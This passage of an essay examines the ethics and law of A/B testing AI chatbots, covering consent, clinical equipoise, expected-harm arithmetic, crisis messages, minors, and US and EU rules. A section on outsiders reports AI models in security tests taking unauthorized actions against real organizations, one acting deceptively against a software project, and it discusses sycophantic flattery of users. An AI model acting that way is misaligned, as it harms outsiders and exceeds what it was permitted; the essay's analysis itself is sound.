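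Grimmelmann also worried about what he called "IRB laundering", in which a university avoids its own rules by letting a company do the part of the research that would need approval. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, explains how the Facebook study could serve as a model for this, even if nobody intended it to. Cornell's review board decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had already collected the data. If that reason is enough, any university can avoid review by finding a company to run the experiment.

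Yarkoni replied that it depends on who started the study. If Facebook designed the experiment for its own purposes and the researchers only later decided to publish it, he saw nothing questionable in what they did and no more need for a review board than in any other in-house test. His reply addresses the charge of laundering but not the complaint about consent, which would be just as strong if nobody had published anything.

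Critics of wider regulation also have a practical objection. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) reports that President Clinton and others had wanted to extend the federal research rules to private companies, but most people in the debate thought this would be cumbersome, especially as most of the studies would be low-risk. With such rules, a Bing user would have to read about fifteen explanations a day. People would soon click "agree" without reading, as they do with terms of service, and Grimmelmann had rightly refused to count that as consent.

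Meyer herself thought that the researchers should have volunteered for review and told people about the study afterwards. When researchers can't ask the subjects to weigh the risks, she argued, somebody less invested in the study should do it for them. So the dispute is mainly about whether users must agree beforehand, and whether a test needs more justification than an untested change. Meyer's argument is stronger for the savings letters, and Grimmelmann's is stronger for the emotion study, at least as described in Facebook's published paper, which presented it as research into human emotions rather than a way to improve the feed.

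### Consent to the test and to the untested change

If the chatbot company must ask for consent before it tests two crisis messages, it seems it must also ask before giving everyone the shorter one, because either way people get a message that nobody has shown to work. The two consistent positions are that the company should ask in both cases or that it need not ask in either.

Asking for consent in both cases respects users' control over what happens to them, but it is demanding. Meyer objected that people can't give informed consent to the unknown effects of an untested policy. This isn't quite right, since patients consent to experimental drugs after learning that nobody knows the effects. Refusal is a bigger problem, because if 5% of users refuse a new model, the company has to keep the old one running for them, perhaps for years.

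During a test of a new policy against the old one, however, the old one is still running, so the company can easily let someone stay on it. This is a good reason to offer opt-outs more often for tests than for permanent changes, even if tests are no more suspicious.

When little is at stake, it is reasonable for a company not to ask for consent, whether it is testing a policy or giving it to everyone. Felten proposed that the need for consent should increase with the risk. Under this proposal, a company can test shades of blue without asking anyone, but riskier tests require explicit consent. Some tests, such as one that tries to provoke ethnic violence, would be wrong even if every participant agreed. Felten applied this scale only to experiments, but it doesn't depend on random assignment. A company that gives everyone a risky new policy has at least as much reason to ask as one that gives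 it to half. This is the best version of the consistent view because it bases the need for consent on what might happen to people, not on how the company assigns them.

Companies may claim that users have consented by using a service that everybody knows runs tests. Felten doubted that this is common knowledge outside the industry. And a person whose employer requires the service, or who needs it to keep track of their children, has little choice about using it. At most, their use shows that they dislike the test less than they would dislike losing their job.

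Felten also suggested a way to learn whether users would agree to a test without telling those in it. The company describes the test to a separate random sample of users and asks whether they would take part. If 950 out of 1,000 say yes, the true share of users who would agree is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. The company can then run the test on other people, whose behaviour the question hasn't affected. But in a test on a million users, about 50,000 would have refused if asked, and the company can't tell who they are. This may be acceptable for a change of wording, but not for something that could do one of those people serious harm. The company could use the same survey before making a change without testing it.

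### Research and product improvement

Some people reject both consistent answers because they think research carries duties that ordinary product decisions do not. American research rules draw a similar line, defining research by its aim of producing general knowledge. According to the medical blog GeriPal, there would have been no controversy if Facebook had studied its users' emotions purely for internal purposes. The users would have seen the same posts. A rule that depends on this distinction gives companies a reason to keep their findings private.

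One reason to give researchers special duties is that they want an answer and may be tempted to neglect the person who provides it. But a product manager also wants something from users that may not be good for them. Mollen looked for a difference that would justify stricter rules for academic research than for other research, and considered how risky the research is, where it takes place, what it is for and who does it. None of these reliably separates the two. For example, company research can be very risky, as when an experimental self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. Mollen was less sure about professional roles, since we expect more of doctors than of salespeople, but doubted that a researcher's duties should depend on their employer.

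Mollen notes that this argument can lead to stricter rules for companies or looser ones for universities. Grimmelmann likewise wrote that if companies don't need consent or oversight for experiments on social media users, people should discuss exempting academics too. Both preferred to extend the rules to companies.

Tom Beauchamp drafted the Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, but later criticized the line it drew between research and ordinary practice. In a speech that Meyer recommended to her readers, he argued that this line has led us to overprotect research subjects and underprotect patients. The same seems true of chatbots. A harmful answer is just as bad for a user if the company gave it to everyone and learned nothing. Special duties make more sense for research that isn't meant to help its participants, and Meyer had also left such research out of her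 defence.

### Two tones and two levels of flattery

Suppose an AI company is choosing between a brisk tone and a warm one for its chatbot, and graders have found the answers equally accurate and helpful. Giving everyone either tone would clearly be permissible, so premises 1 and 2 hold. The test adds little risk, unless some users have become attached to the old tone, as many had to GPT-4o. Assigning the tones at random wrongs nobody, since users who get brisk answers for a week are hardly being treated unjustly.

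The premise that the test would produce valuable knowledge is doubtful, because if the tones are equally helpful, it isn't obvious what the company hopes to learn. It might want to know whether people ask more follow-up questions when the chatbot is warm, or are more likely to notice its mistakes when it is brisk. Graders can't tell it that, and the answer would help users. Tone is also partly a matter of taste, so the choice fails Meyer's condition about preferences. The company could address this by letting people switch from the tone it assigns them. It should say somewhere that it tests tones, but it doesn't need to ask each user for permission.

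Now suppose the same company compares mild flattery, which thanks users for good questions, with strong flattery, which tells them that a bad business plan is brilliant. People who get the strong version keep using the chatbot for longer. It would be wrong for the company to give everyone that version, because it misleads people about things that matter to them. Premise 2 is therefore false in this case, and the argument doesn't support the test. As with the election, the company should drop the strong version instead of measuring how well it works.

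The test would also fail on other grounds. If the strong version increased use, the company would have a reason to adopt it, so the knowledge would benefit the company more than its users. The company might also learn which users are most susceptible to praise, the kind of information that worried Felten. A company could make this test look like the test of tones by calling the strong version "warmer".

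Some questions about flattery are still worth testing, because nobody can be sure in advance how much encouragement helps a beginner, as Pearson discovered with its programming students. A company could compare no praise with honest praise for real progress, and measure how much people learn. It would be permissible to give either version to everyone, so the argument would cover the test. To measure the harm done by strong flattery, the company could recruit adult volunteers, tell them that some of the answers may be misleading, and correct any false praise afterwards. The volunteers would probably be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the study might underestimate the harm, but that doesn't entitle the company to mislead people who never agreed to it.

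## Tests that withhold a protection or put outsiders at risk

Users in a test of two tones keep all their protections. But a company may want to know whether a safeguard works, and the obvious test is to compare users who have it with users who don't. If the safeguard works, the users without it face a danger that the company could have protected them from.

Doctors face this problem whenever they compare a promising new treatment with an old one. The traditional answer is that a trial is ethical only in equipoise, when nobody knows which treatment is better, because a doctor who does know must offer patients the better one. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, pointed out that this rule, taken literally, would forbid almost every trial. Researchers usually test a treatment because they have some reason to think it will work. Even if the evidence is evenly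 balanced at the start, it no longer is once the first patients' results come in. Those results count as much towards the final answer as the last patients' do, so a researcher who has qualms about enrolling patients near the end should have had the same qualms near the start.

Freedman called this fragile balance "theoretical equipoise" and proposed a weaker condition, clinical equipoise, which exists when competent experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better. A researcher may strongly prefer the new treatment, even for her own family, as long as she recognizes that responsible colleagues prefer the old one. A patient probably sees her rather than one of those colleagues by chance, and her hunch has no special authority. For a trial to be ethical, Freedman also required that it have a reasonable prospect of settling the disagreement.

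Equipoise has critics, but *In the Literature* (2004) describes a defence of it by Miller and Weijer, who argued that a patient's consent alone can't justify a trial, because doctors also have duties to their patients. A chatbot company is not its users' doctor and owes most of them less. But if it has built a detector for users in crisis and decided what those users will see, it has taken on some responsibility for them.

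### When experts disagree about a safeguard

Whether equipoise holds depends on what the control group gets. A company might compare a crisis referral with no referral. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found only two randomized trials of whether crisis lines work, but it is still hard to imagine a responsible expert recommending that a chatbot show a suicidal person nothing. Clinical equipoise requires experts on both sides, so this test would not meet that standard. Freedman used the same reasoning against trials of quack cancer cures that no expert supports.

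Researchers can avoid the problem by giving both groups the referral and testing an addition to it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, did this on Koko, an app whose users help each other with distress. The app showed a list of crisis services to all 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. It then asked a random half how likely they were to use the services, and those who hesitated could read short answers to common fears, such as the fear that a call will bring the police. Among people who answered follow-up questions some hours later, the group with this addition was 23% more likely to have used a crisis service.

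Other companies can still be uncertain whether to copy the addition, because Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried something similar on a Dutch helpline's website and found no such gain. Of the people who read answers to their own concern, 33.1% opened the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read general advice. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the first group did say they were more likely to contact the helpline later. The Dutch study measured clicks on a helpline's own site, while Koko's relied on people's memories of what they had done, so a chatbot company can't learn from either what its own users would do. *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* calls this kind of doubt "contextual equipoise". Doctors may know that a drug cures malaria without knowing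 whether a particular programme will get it to patients. Similarly, a company can be sure that it should mention the helpline without knowing whether the longer or the shorter message gets more people to call.

Whether there is equipoise about a refusal rule depends on the request. No expert would defend a test arm that gave suicidal people instructions for suicide, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse such requests and show crisis resources. But experts could reasonably disagree about whether a strict or a lenient rule does more harm when somebody who has shown no sign of distress asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous. The strict rule would turn away worried parents and nurses, and the lenient one would occasionally help a person who was hiding a plan to overdose.

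They disagree even more about limits on long emotional conversations. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that people who stopped using AI became less lonely than a control group, especially those who had had a ChatGPT account for a long time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed 439 people without randomizing them, found an association between heavier chatbot use and lower well-being, through less in-person contact. But *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant difference in loneliness after three weeks between people who talked to a companion chatbot every day and people who played word games.

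A limit could also do harm itself. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had relied on a chatbot for more than a year and felt rejection and something like grief when an update made it colder. Experts disagree even about reminders that a chatbot is not human. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, two researchers think such reminders could increase the distress of people who are already isolated. A test could help settle this disagreement, but WUWM (2026) reports that New York and California are asking companies to add reminders. Where the law requires a reminder, a company can test its timing or wording but can't leave it out.

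### Counting the expected harm

Equipoise determines when a test may start, but it doesn't measure how much harm the test will cause or prevent. Suppose a chatbot with its current safeguard causes 10 harms per 100,000 conversations. The company thinks a new version of the safeguard has a 70% chance of reducing this rate to 8 and a 30% chance of raising it to 11. If it gives everyone the new version untested, it should expect 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 11 = 8.9 harms per 100,000 conversations.

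If the company tests the new version on half of its users, the expected rate during the test is halfway between 10 and 8.9, or 9.45. Afterwards the company gives everyone the better version. There is a 70% chance that this is the new one, with 8 harms, and a 30% chance that it is the old one, with 10, so the expected rate is 8.6. Compared with adopting the new version untested, the test adds 0.55 harms per 100,000 while it runs and prevents 0.3 per 100,000 afterwards. The test therefore reduces total harm if the period after it is more than about 1.8 times as long as the test (0.55 / 0.3).

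For a chatbot with 10 million conversations a month, a one-month test would cause 55 more harms than untested adoption in the first month and prevent 30 in every month after that, for a net reduction of 275 over a year. This assumes that without a test the company would never notice that the new version was worse. If it would notice after a few months, the test would prevent fewer harms. But if the company would otherwise have kept the old version, the test would reduce expected harms from 1,000 a month to 945, starting on the first day.

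All the savings come from cases where the new version is worse, because otherwise the company adopts it anyway, so the company gains less from a test when it is more confident in the new version.

| Chance that the new version is better | Adopted untested | During the test | After the test | Time needed after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.50 | 9.75 | 9.00 | 0.5 times its length |
| 70% | 8.90 | 9.45 | 8.60 | 1.8 times |
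| 95% | 8.15 | 9.08 | 8.10 | 18.5 times |
| 99% | 8.03 | 9.02 | 8.02 | About 100 times |

If the company is 95% confident that the new version is better, a one-month test would take a year and a half to reduce total harm, and the company will probably have replaced the model by then. It should adopt the new version and watch for problems. Clinical equipoise would usually rule out the test too, since few informed experts would still prefer the old version. At 70% confidence, the company already leans towards the new version, so theoretical equipoise fails, but the test still reduces total harm within three months. The calculation therefore supports Freedman's weaker condition, clinical equipoise. But it depends on the company's guess, and a team that has spent months building a safeguard may say 95% when 70% would be more realistic.

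A test that is too small can be worse than none. With 5 million conversations in each arm, the one-month test would pick the better version about 98% of the time. With 100,000 in each arm, the company should expect 10 harms under the old version and either 8 or 11 under the new one. Chance can easily reverse such small differences, so the arm with fewer harms would have the better version only about two-thirds of the time. A company that followed the result would expect about 9.2 harms per 100,000 conversations from then on, more than the 8.9 it would expect if it adopted the new version untested. The company would do better to weigh the result against what it believed before, but so little data would rarely change its mind, and half of the users in the test would have had the worse version for little gain.

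The calculation also treats all harms as interchangeable. A user who gets a useless answer during the test may benefit from better answers later, but if the harm is death, the 55 additional people who die in the first month gain nothing from the 30 lives saved in each later month. The total still favours the test, but the test is much harder to justify to their families. Irreversible harm doesn't justify adopting the new version untested either, because there is a 30% chance that it would cause 100 more deaths a month than the old one, and there would be no control group to reveal this. The company should first learn what it can from replayed conversations and volunteers. If it still needs a live test, it should count something that comes before the harm, such as dangerous advice in replies, so that it can act before many people have followed the advice.

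### Stopping early

Before a test begins, a company should decide which results would end it early. Freedman thought a trial should stop once no open-minded expert who saw the results would still favour the losing arm, even if the planned end was months away.

A written rule prevents the company from reacting to noise. If two versions are equally safe and the company checks the results five times at the usual 5% threshold, at least one check has about a 14% chance of showing a false difference. Early checks therefore need a stricter threshold, which the effect of a serious fault would still easily exceed. If a bug in the new safeguard raised the rate from 10 to 50 harms per 100,000, the one-month test would record about 83 harms under the new version on the first day and 17 under the old one. If the rate rose only to 11, the difference would probably still look like chance at the end of the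 month.

A rule also can't help with harm that the company never hears about. Only 41% of the Koko participants answered the follow-up questions. Half of those who did not answer were at high risk, compared with 46% of those who did. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that the people in most danger may be less likely to answer.

In medicine, a committee independent of the researchers often watches the results during a trial, and the researchers don't see them. Freedman agreed that this reduces bias but denied that it relieves researchers of their duty. He compared a researcher who agrees not to know the results to a doctor who never calls the laboratory about a patient's test. In an AI company, independence would be useful mainly because the team that built a feature wants to launch it. When OpenAI tested its flattering update to GPT-4o, it gave favourable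 numbers more weight than its own testers' doubts. A monitor from outside the product team, with daily counts of harm and the power to end a test without permission, would have less reason to do that.

### Minors and people in crisis

Van der Burgt and colleagues admitted only people who said they were at least 16 and gave informed consent. They sent anyone who already expected to contact the helpline straight to its contact details, so that the study would not delay them. The study by Jaroszewski and colleagues had neither protection. Its participants were users of the Koko app who had only accepted the app's terms and conditions, and the app did not record their ages. In a separate survey of Koko users, the average age was about 18, so many of the participants were probably minors.

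A later Koko experiment was limited to people aged 18 to 25, but it caused more controversy. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, tested a one-minute exercise in which people in distress made a safety plan. According to a Motherboard article reproduced on downes.ca, the 374 participants either got the number of a crisis line or did the exercise, which ended with information about a crisis line. Those who did the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later and were more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources.

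The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called the study "completely, horribly unethical" because it tried an unproven method on people who might be suicidal. Koko's founder, Rob Morris, replied that asking for consent at such a moment would drive many people away before they reached any help. Both groups were told about a crisis line, so the study did not withhold the usual protection. Caplan's objection is to the exercise, which might have made some people feel worse. That is a good reason to test it first on people who are not in danger and to follow participants for longer than ten minutes.

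Excluding everyone in a crisis would also leave nobody on whom to test a crisis message. Morgiève, Manon and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation*, plan to randomize suicidal young people between professional help and a list of resources. A reasonable policy for a chatbot company is to keep minors and people in crisis out of tests unrelated to their safety, such as tests of the chatbot's tone. The company could include them in tests of their own safeguards if people in both arms keep the protection they already have. Minors would also need a parent's agreement, unless asking for it would itself put the child at risk.

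Exclusion never works perfectly, because the company has to recognize the people it wants to exclude. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A test on a million users would therefore include about 1,500 such people in a given week. Koko's software caught 64% of the posts that suggested a crisis, and a similarly accurate detector would leave about 540 of them in the test. A newer system may not do much better, since Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026) reports that OpenAI's health tool raised alerts inconsistently even when users described specific plans to harm themselves. Companies should assume that any large test includes people in crisis and should not run an arm that would endanger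 them.

### Giving everyone the safeguard in random order

A company can give a safeguard to everyone in stages, in a random order, instead of leaving a control group without it. Norway's wine and spirits chain agreed to introduce its longer opening hours this way. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. As *The stepped wedge trial design* explains, each group moves from the old policy to the new one at a randomly chosen step, until all of them have it. The researchers compare groups that have moved with groups that are still waiting.

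Choosing at random who gets a protection first works best when the company can't launch it everywhere at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the gradual release of an optional feature that may alert a friend or relative if automated systems and trained reviewers find signs that a user is in danger. Reviewers take time to hire and train, so some users may have to wait anyway. If the company picks those users at random, it can learn whether the feature helps without making the wait any longer. It should compare everyone who has access with everyone who doesn't, and include users who have access but never name a contact.

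If the company could launch a safeguard everywhere immediately, phasing it in may withhold it from more conversations than an ordinary test would. Suppose a quarter of users get the safeguard in the first month, half in the second, three quarters in the third and everyone in the fourth. The conversations without it add up to a month and a half of the chatbot's traffic, compared with half a month in a one-month test that splits users equally. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* warns that longer trials can have this problem.

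The promise that everyone will eventually get the safeguard is also only partly reassuring. *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* notes that when new people join at each step, some of them never receive the new policy. Someone who has a crisis in the first month is not helped by a safeguard that reaches their region in the fourth. The company must also be willing to break its promise if early results show that the safeguard does harm.

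### People who never used the product

A user can agree to a test, leave it or stop using the product, but the people whom the user or the AI deals with have none of these choices. For example, an agent with email access may send a false claim to hundreds of strangers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put outsiders at risk in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models to compare two practice environments. In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted deceptively against a real software project. A project maintainer stopped the attempt, and AISI found no resulting harm.

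AISI had given the models internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most that the models could do. Nobody would have released the models in that form, so this exercise isn't covered by the argument that a test is permissible when both of the policies it compares are permissible. Such a test can still be worthwhile, since it is better to discover dangerous abilities before criminals do, but the people running it have to keep the danger from reaching anyone outside the test.

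AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour began on July 25, but general security monitoring raised no alarm until July 28. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour, so live monitoring of the runs could have made a large difference. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*, 2026) that "you just don't test without monitoring".

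Checking the records after a test is a poor substitute for preventing harm to outsiders during it. Anthropic (2026) searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August.

AISI paused its most dangerous tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. In a later analysis, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

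A company can't completely isolate the agents it tests on live customers, because customers want them to interact with the outside world. Suppose one version of an agent asks the user before emailing a stranger and another doesn't. The company could limit how many strangers each version can contact per day, block attachments, and monitor both versions for complaints as well as user satisfaction. Every message should include a notice that an AI sent it and a way for the recipient to stop further messages, since a stranger can't change the user's settings.

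## Consent, notice and outside review: law and company practice

A university researcher normally needs a review board's approval to compare two crisis messages, but an AI company usually doesn't need approval to run the same comparison on its own users. This is because the main American rules on human research depend on who funds or conducts a study. European rules depend more on what an AI system is for and what personal data it uses.

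### The Common Rule and its waiver

Most federal agencies that deal with research on people follow the Common Rule, which covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). The rule therefore usually does not cover a test that a company pays for itself. A test meant only to choose between two versions of a product also does not fit well with the rule's definition of research, which requires an aim of "generalizable knowledge".

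If the rule did apply, changing a chatbot's replies in order to study the users would count as an intervention. The company would need a board's approval and, normally, informed consent. It would have to explain the purpose, procedures, expected duration and foreseeable risks, and tell people that they could refuse or leave without penalty. The board could waive consent under section 46.116(f) only if it found that:

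1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. they could not practicably do it without identifiable information, if they use any;
4. the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare;
5. the subjects will learn more about the study afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. A test comparing a warm tone with a brisk one could probably meet this condition. The second condition is harder to meet, because a website can easily ask every user to click to consent. The company would have to show that asking would spoil the result, for example because people who know about the test would pay unusual attention to the tone.

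Asking for consent is easier to show as impracticable for the crisis message, since a consent form might drive away a person who needs the helpline. The board would have more trouble with the first condition. Both messages give the number, but if one discourages people from calling, someone could die. A board might reasonably want results from volunteers first.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for clinical investigations of medical products, which apply even when the research is privately funded. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) allows a similar waiver for investigations with minimal risk. These rules could matter for a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, if the FDA regulates it as a medical device, but they don't matter for most general chatbots.

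### Maryland's wider law

A 2002 Maryland law requires anyone conducting research on people to follow the federal rules, even without federal funding. In a letter to the governor, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained that the law keeps the federal exemptions for certain kinds of research. He also quoted federal advice that researchers should not decide whether their own studies are exempt.

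Grimmelmann and Henry accused Facebook and OkCupid of breaking this law. In their 2014 letter, which MediaPost quotes, they wrote that the companies had done "almost none" of what the law required, such as describing the experiments, disclosing the risks and letting people opt out. The state's attorney general at the time, Doug Gansler, said his office would review the allegations, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*. No court seems to have ruled on them.

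Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that this reading would make very basic experiments legally risky in all sorts of industries. That fear seems exaggerated, because the statute, reproduced in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements*, gives "research" its federal meaning. A company testing a button can therefore answer that it was not seeking general knowledge. Facebook could hardly say that about a study it had helped to publish in a scientific journal as a finding about human emotions. AI companies are somewhere in between, because they run tests to make product decisions and then publish some results in safety reports.

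The state has limited means of enforcement. The attorney general may ask a court to stop unlawful research but, under the 2005 version in Justia's *Maryland Health*, may not sue if a federal agency has decided that an investigation isn't warranted. The law also requires review boards to show their minutes to anyone who asks, after removing confidential parts, according to the Maryland Attorney General.

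### The DETOUR Act and bills about children

The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), or DETOUR Act, was a bill that would have covered company experiments directly. It would have applied to online services with more than 100 million logged-in users in a 30-day period. These companies would have needed each user's express consent before dividing users into groups for "covered research", and agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted as consent.

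"Covered research" meant behavioural or psychological research with interventions designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. Facebook's emotion study would clearly qualify, but a test of two prices would not, and a test of two refusal rules probably wouldn't either. Testing a warm tone might qualify if the company wanted it to cheer people up, and so might testing a crisis message meant to calm them.

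The bill would also have required a company doing such research to:

- tell the users involved about the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days;
- tell the public, equally often, about covered research meant to increase engagement or sales;
- let users who had consented change their minds later;
- set up a review board with the power to approve, change or reject each study.

The company would have had to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, the board members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest. If the company found that a user had not properly consented, it would have had two business days to get consent. Otherwise it would have had to delete the user's data from the study or, if it couldn't, stop the study.

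Earlier versions of the bill covered more kinds of research. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* quotes wording that required informed consent for dividing users into groups for any "behavioral or psychological experiments or studies". Almost every A/B test that counts clicks could fall under that wording. The 2023 bill covered only research on emotions, which excluded most product tests.

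The 2023 bill still treated tests more strictly than untested changes. A company would have needed consent to give a more emotionally manipulative chatbot to half its users, but the consent rule would not have stopped it from giving that chatbot to everyone. The bill banned some designs outright, such as interfaces that trick people into giving up data, but not all emotional manipulation. Its rule for minors had a similar flaw. People under 17 could not give valid consent, and the bill did not provide for parents to consent for them. A company could therefore have changed a crisis message for all teenagers on a guess, but might not have been allowed to compare two messages to see which one helped them.

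Congress did not pass the bill, and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct.

The House of Representatives passed a newer bill, the KIDS Act, on June 29, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act Section-by-Section*, from Rep. Guthrie's office, says the bill would bar platforms from knowingly doing market or product research on people under 17, except to improve privacy, security, safety or transparency. The exception would probably cover a test of two crisis messages, but it would not cover a test of which tone keeps teenagers online longer.

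However, this ban applies only to platforms whose main purpose is sharing content that users make, and where users can find and follow each other. Most chatbots don't fit that description. A separate part of the bill would require chatbots to give crisis hotline information when a user brings up suicide. A company could still test the wording, but both versions would have to include the hotline.

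The Senate's own bill, as introduced, had a section on market research. According to The Lobby News' *S. 1748*, this section would ban research on children under 13 and require parental consent for research on those under 17. A Senate committee approved an amended version of the bill on August 5, 2026. Without a safety exception, a consent rule like this could discourage the tests that teenagers most need, since a teenager in a crisis may not want a parent to know.

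### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies that develop the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires consent or notice for an ordinary A/B test. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

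A test could still fall under these laws if it caused a serious incident. SB 53 also requires a company to publish certain information before it deploys a new frontier model, but its definition of "deploy" excludes giving people a model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it. A company might argue that a small A/B test is an evaluation, but this argument would be weak if the users thought they were getting the ordinary product.

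American consumer law applies both to A/B tests and to policies deployed without testing. A company can't excuse lying to customers on the grounds that it lied to only 2% of them. Dickinson argues that existing law covers online deception, and that new limits on the technology would obstruct good uses as well as bad ones. He also notes that the FTC can enforce little of this law, since it brings a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of reports of online fraud. He would rely more on private lawsuits, but users can't sue over tests they don't know about.

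### The European Union

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 come closest to a law on AI experiments. They cover tests of "high-risk" systems in real-world conditions before the systems go on the market. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes choosing job applicants, grading students, deciding who gets credit and assisting the police.

Suppose a company in the EU has built a tool that ranks job applicants and wants to test it on real applicants before release. It must send a test plan to a national authority. If the authority does not object within 30 days, the company may start the test, unless national law requires explicit approval. The company must also register the test in an EU database. The test may last six months, and the company can extend it by six more if it explains why to the authority.

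Except in some police work, the participants must give informed consent beforehand, and the company must keep a dated record of it. They need to know what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask the company to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. The company must also protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability.

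Most chatbot tests fall outside these articles for one of two reasons. A general chatbot is not a high-risk system just because people discuss jobs or suicide with it. And the articles cover testing before a product reaches the market, while most A/B tests compare versions of a product already in use. Tests of a new crisis message, a warmer tone or a shorter programming plan would normally not be covered. A chatbot designed to screen job applicants would be high-risk, but after launch the Act's ordinary duties for high-risk systems would apply instead of the consent rule for early tests.

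The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, changed little for ordinary chatbot tests and did not make general chatbots high-risk. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and must tell people what it uses the data for. Consent is one basis. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of its users. If the company relies on legitimate interests, users can object, and it must then stop using their data this way unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

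The GDPR's rules are stricter for health data, which would probably include a message about wanting to die. The company would need explicit consent or one of a few other justifications to use such messages in a test, and it may also need to assess the risks to users' privacy beforehand. These requirements apply whether or not users are randomly assigned, so the company would also need a legal basis to study conversations after giving everyone the shorter crisis message. However, the GDPR mainly regulates the use of personal data, so it offers less protection against a test that changes users' experience but records almost nothing.

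### What companies tell users and how they review tests

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 privacy policies both list improving their services and doing research among their reasons for using personal data. Google's says that the company uses information from existing services to develop new ones. These clauses tell users that their data may be used in a study, but not that they may be randomly assigned a version or that they are currently in a test. A setting that keeps conversations out of training doesn't opt a user out of A/B tests, because it controls how the data is used, not which version the user gets.

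Grimmelmann refused to count such clauses as consent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, also complained to the FTC about Facebook's emotion study, according to the law article *Informed Consent for Human Testing* (2016).

In October 2014, after the scandal, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced closer review of research on particular groups of people or on deeply personal subjects such as emotions. The review panel would include senior researchers and engineers as well as legal, privacy and policy staff. The company also added training on research to its programme for new engineers. The panel was internal, and the announcement promised users neither notice nor an opt-out. The changes would address the worry that nobody had considered the risks, but not the complaint that users hadn't been asked.

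Google DeepMind's ethics committee for research on human behaviour reviews studies with recruited participants. None of the three AI companies seems to have published a comparable procedure for A/B tests on ordinary users.

Anthropic has described how it reviewed a different kind of research, studies by outside researchers of how people use Claude. In 2026, it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, choose the research questions. Anthropic used its software to answer them from about 250,000 conversations for each group, without showing the researchers any conversation. Anthropic reports that its legal and privacy teams reviewed the plans, and that outside specialists at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed. The researchers could publish findings inconvenient for the company, which could request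 changes only to protect privacy or confidential information, ensure accuracy or prevent misuse.

Nobody in these studies got a different policy, so the review did not have to consider how a worse policy might affect people. The review was only partly independent because Anthropic's staff decided which results to share, and they removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups the software had sorted answers into. Still, the company gave up control over the conclusions, and it could do the same for some of its A/B tests. The work took about six months from the first partnerships to publication, which would be too slow for a routine test but reasonable for a study of emotional dependence.

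### How opting out biases a test

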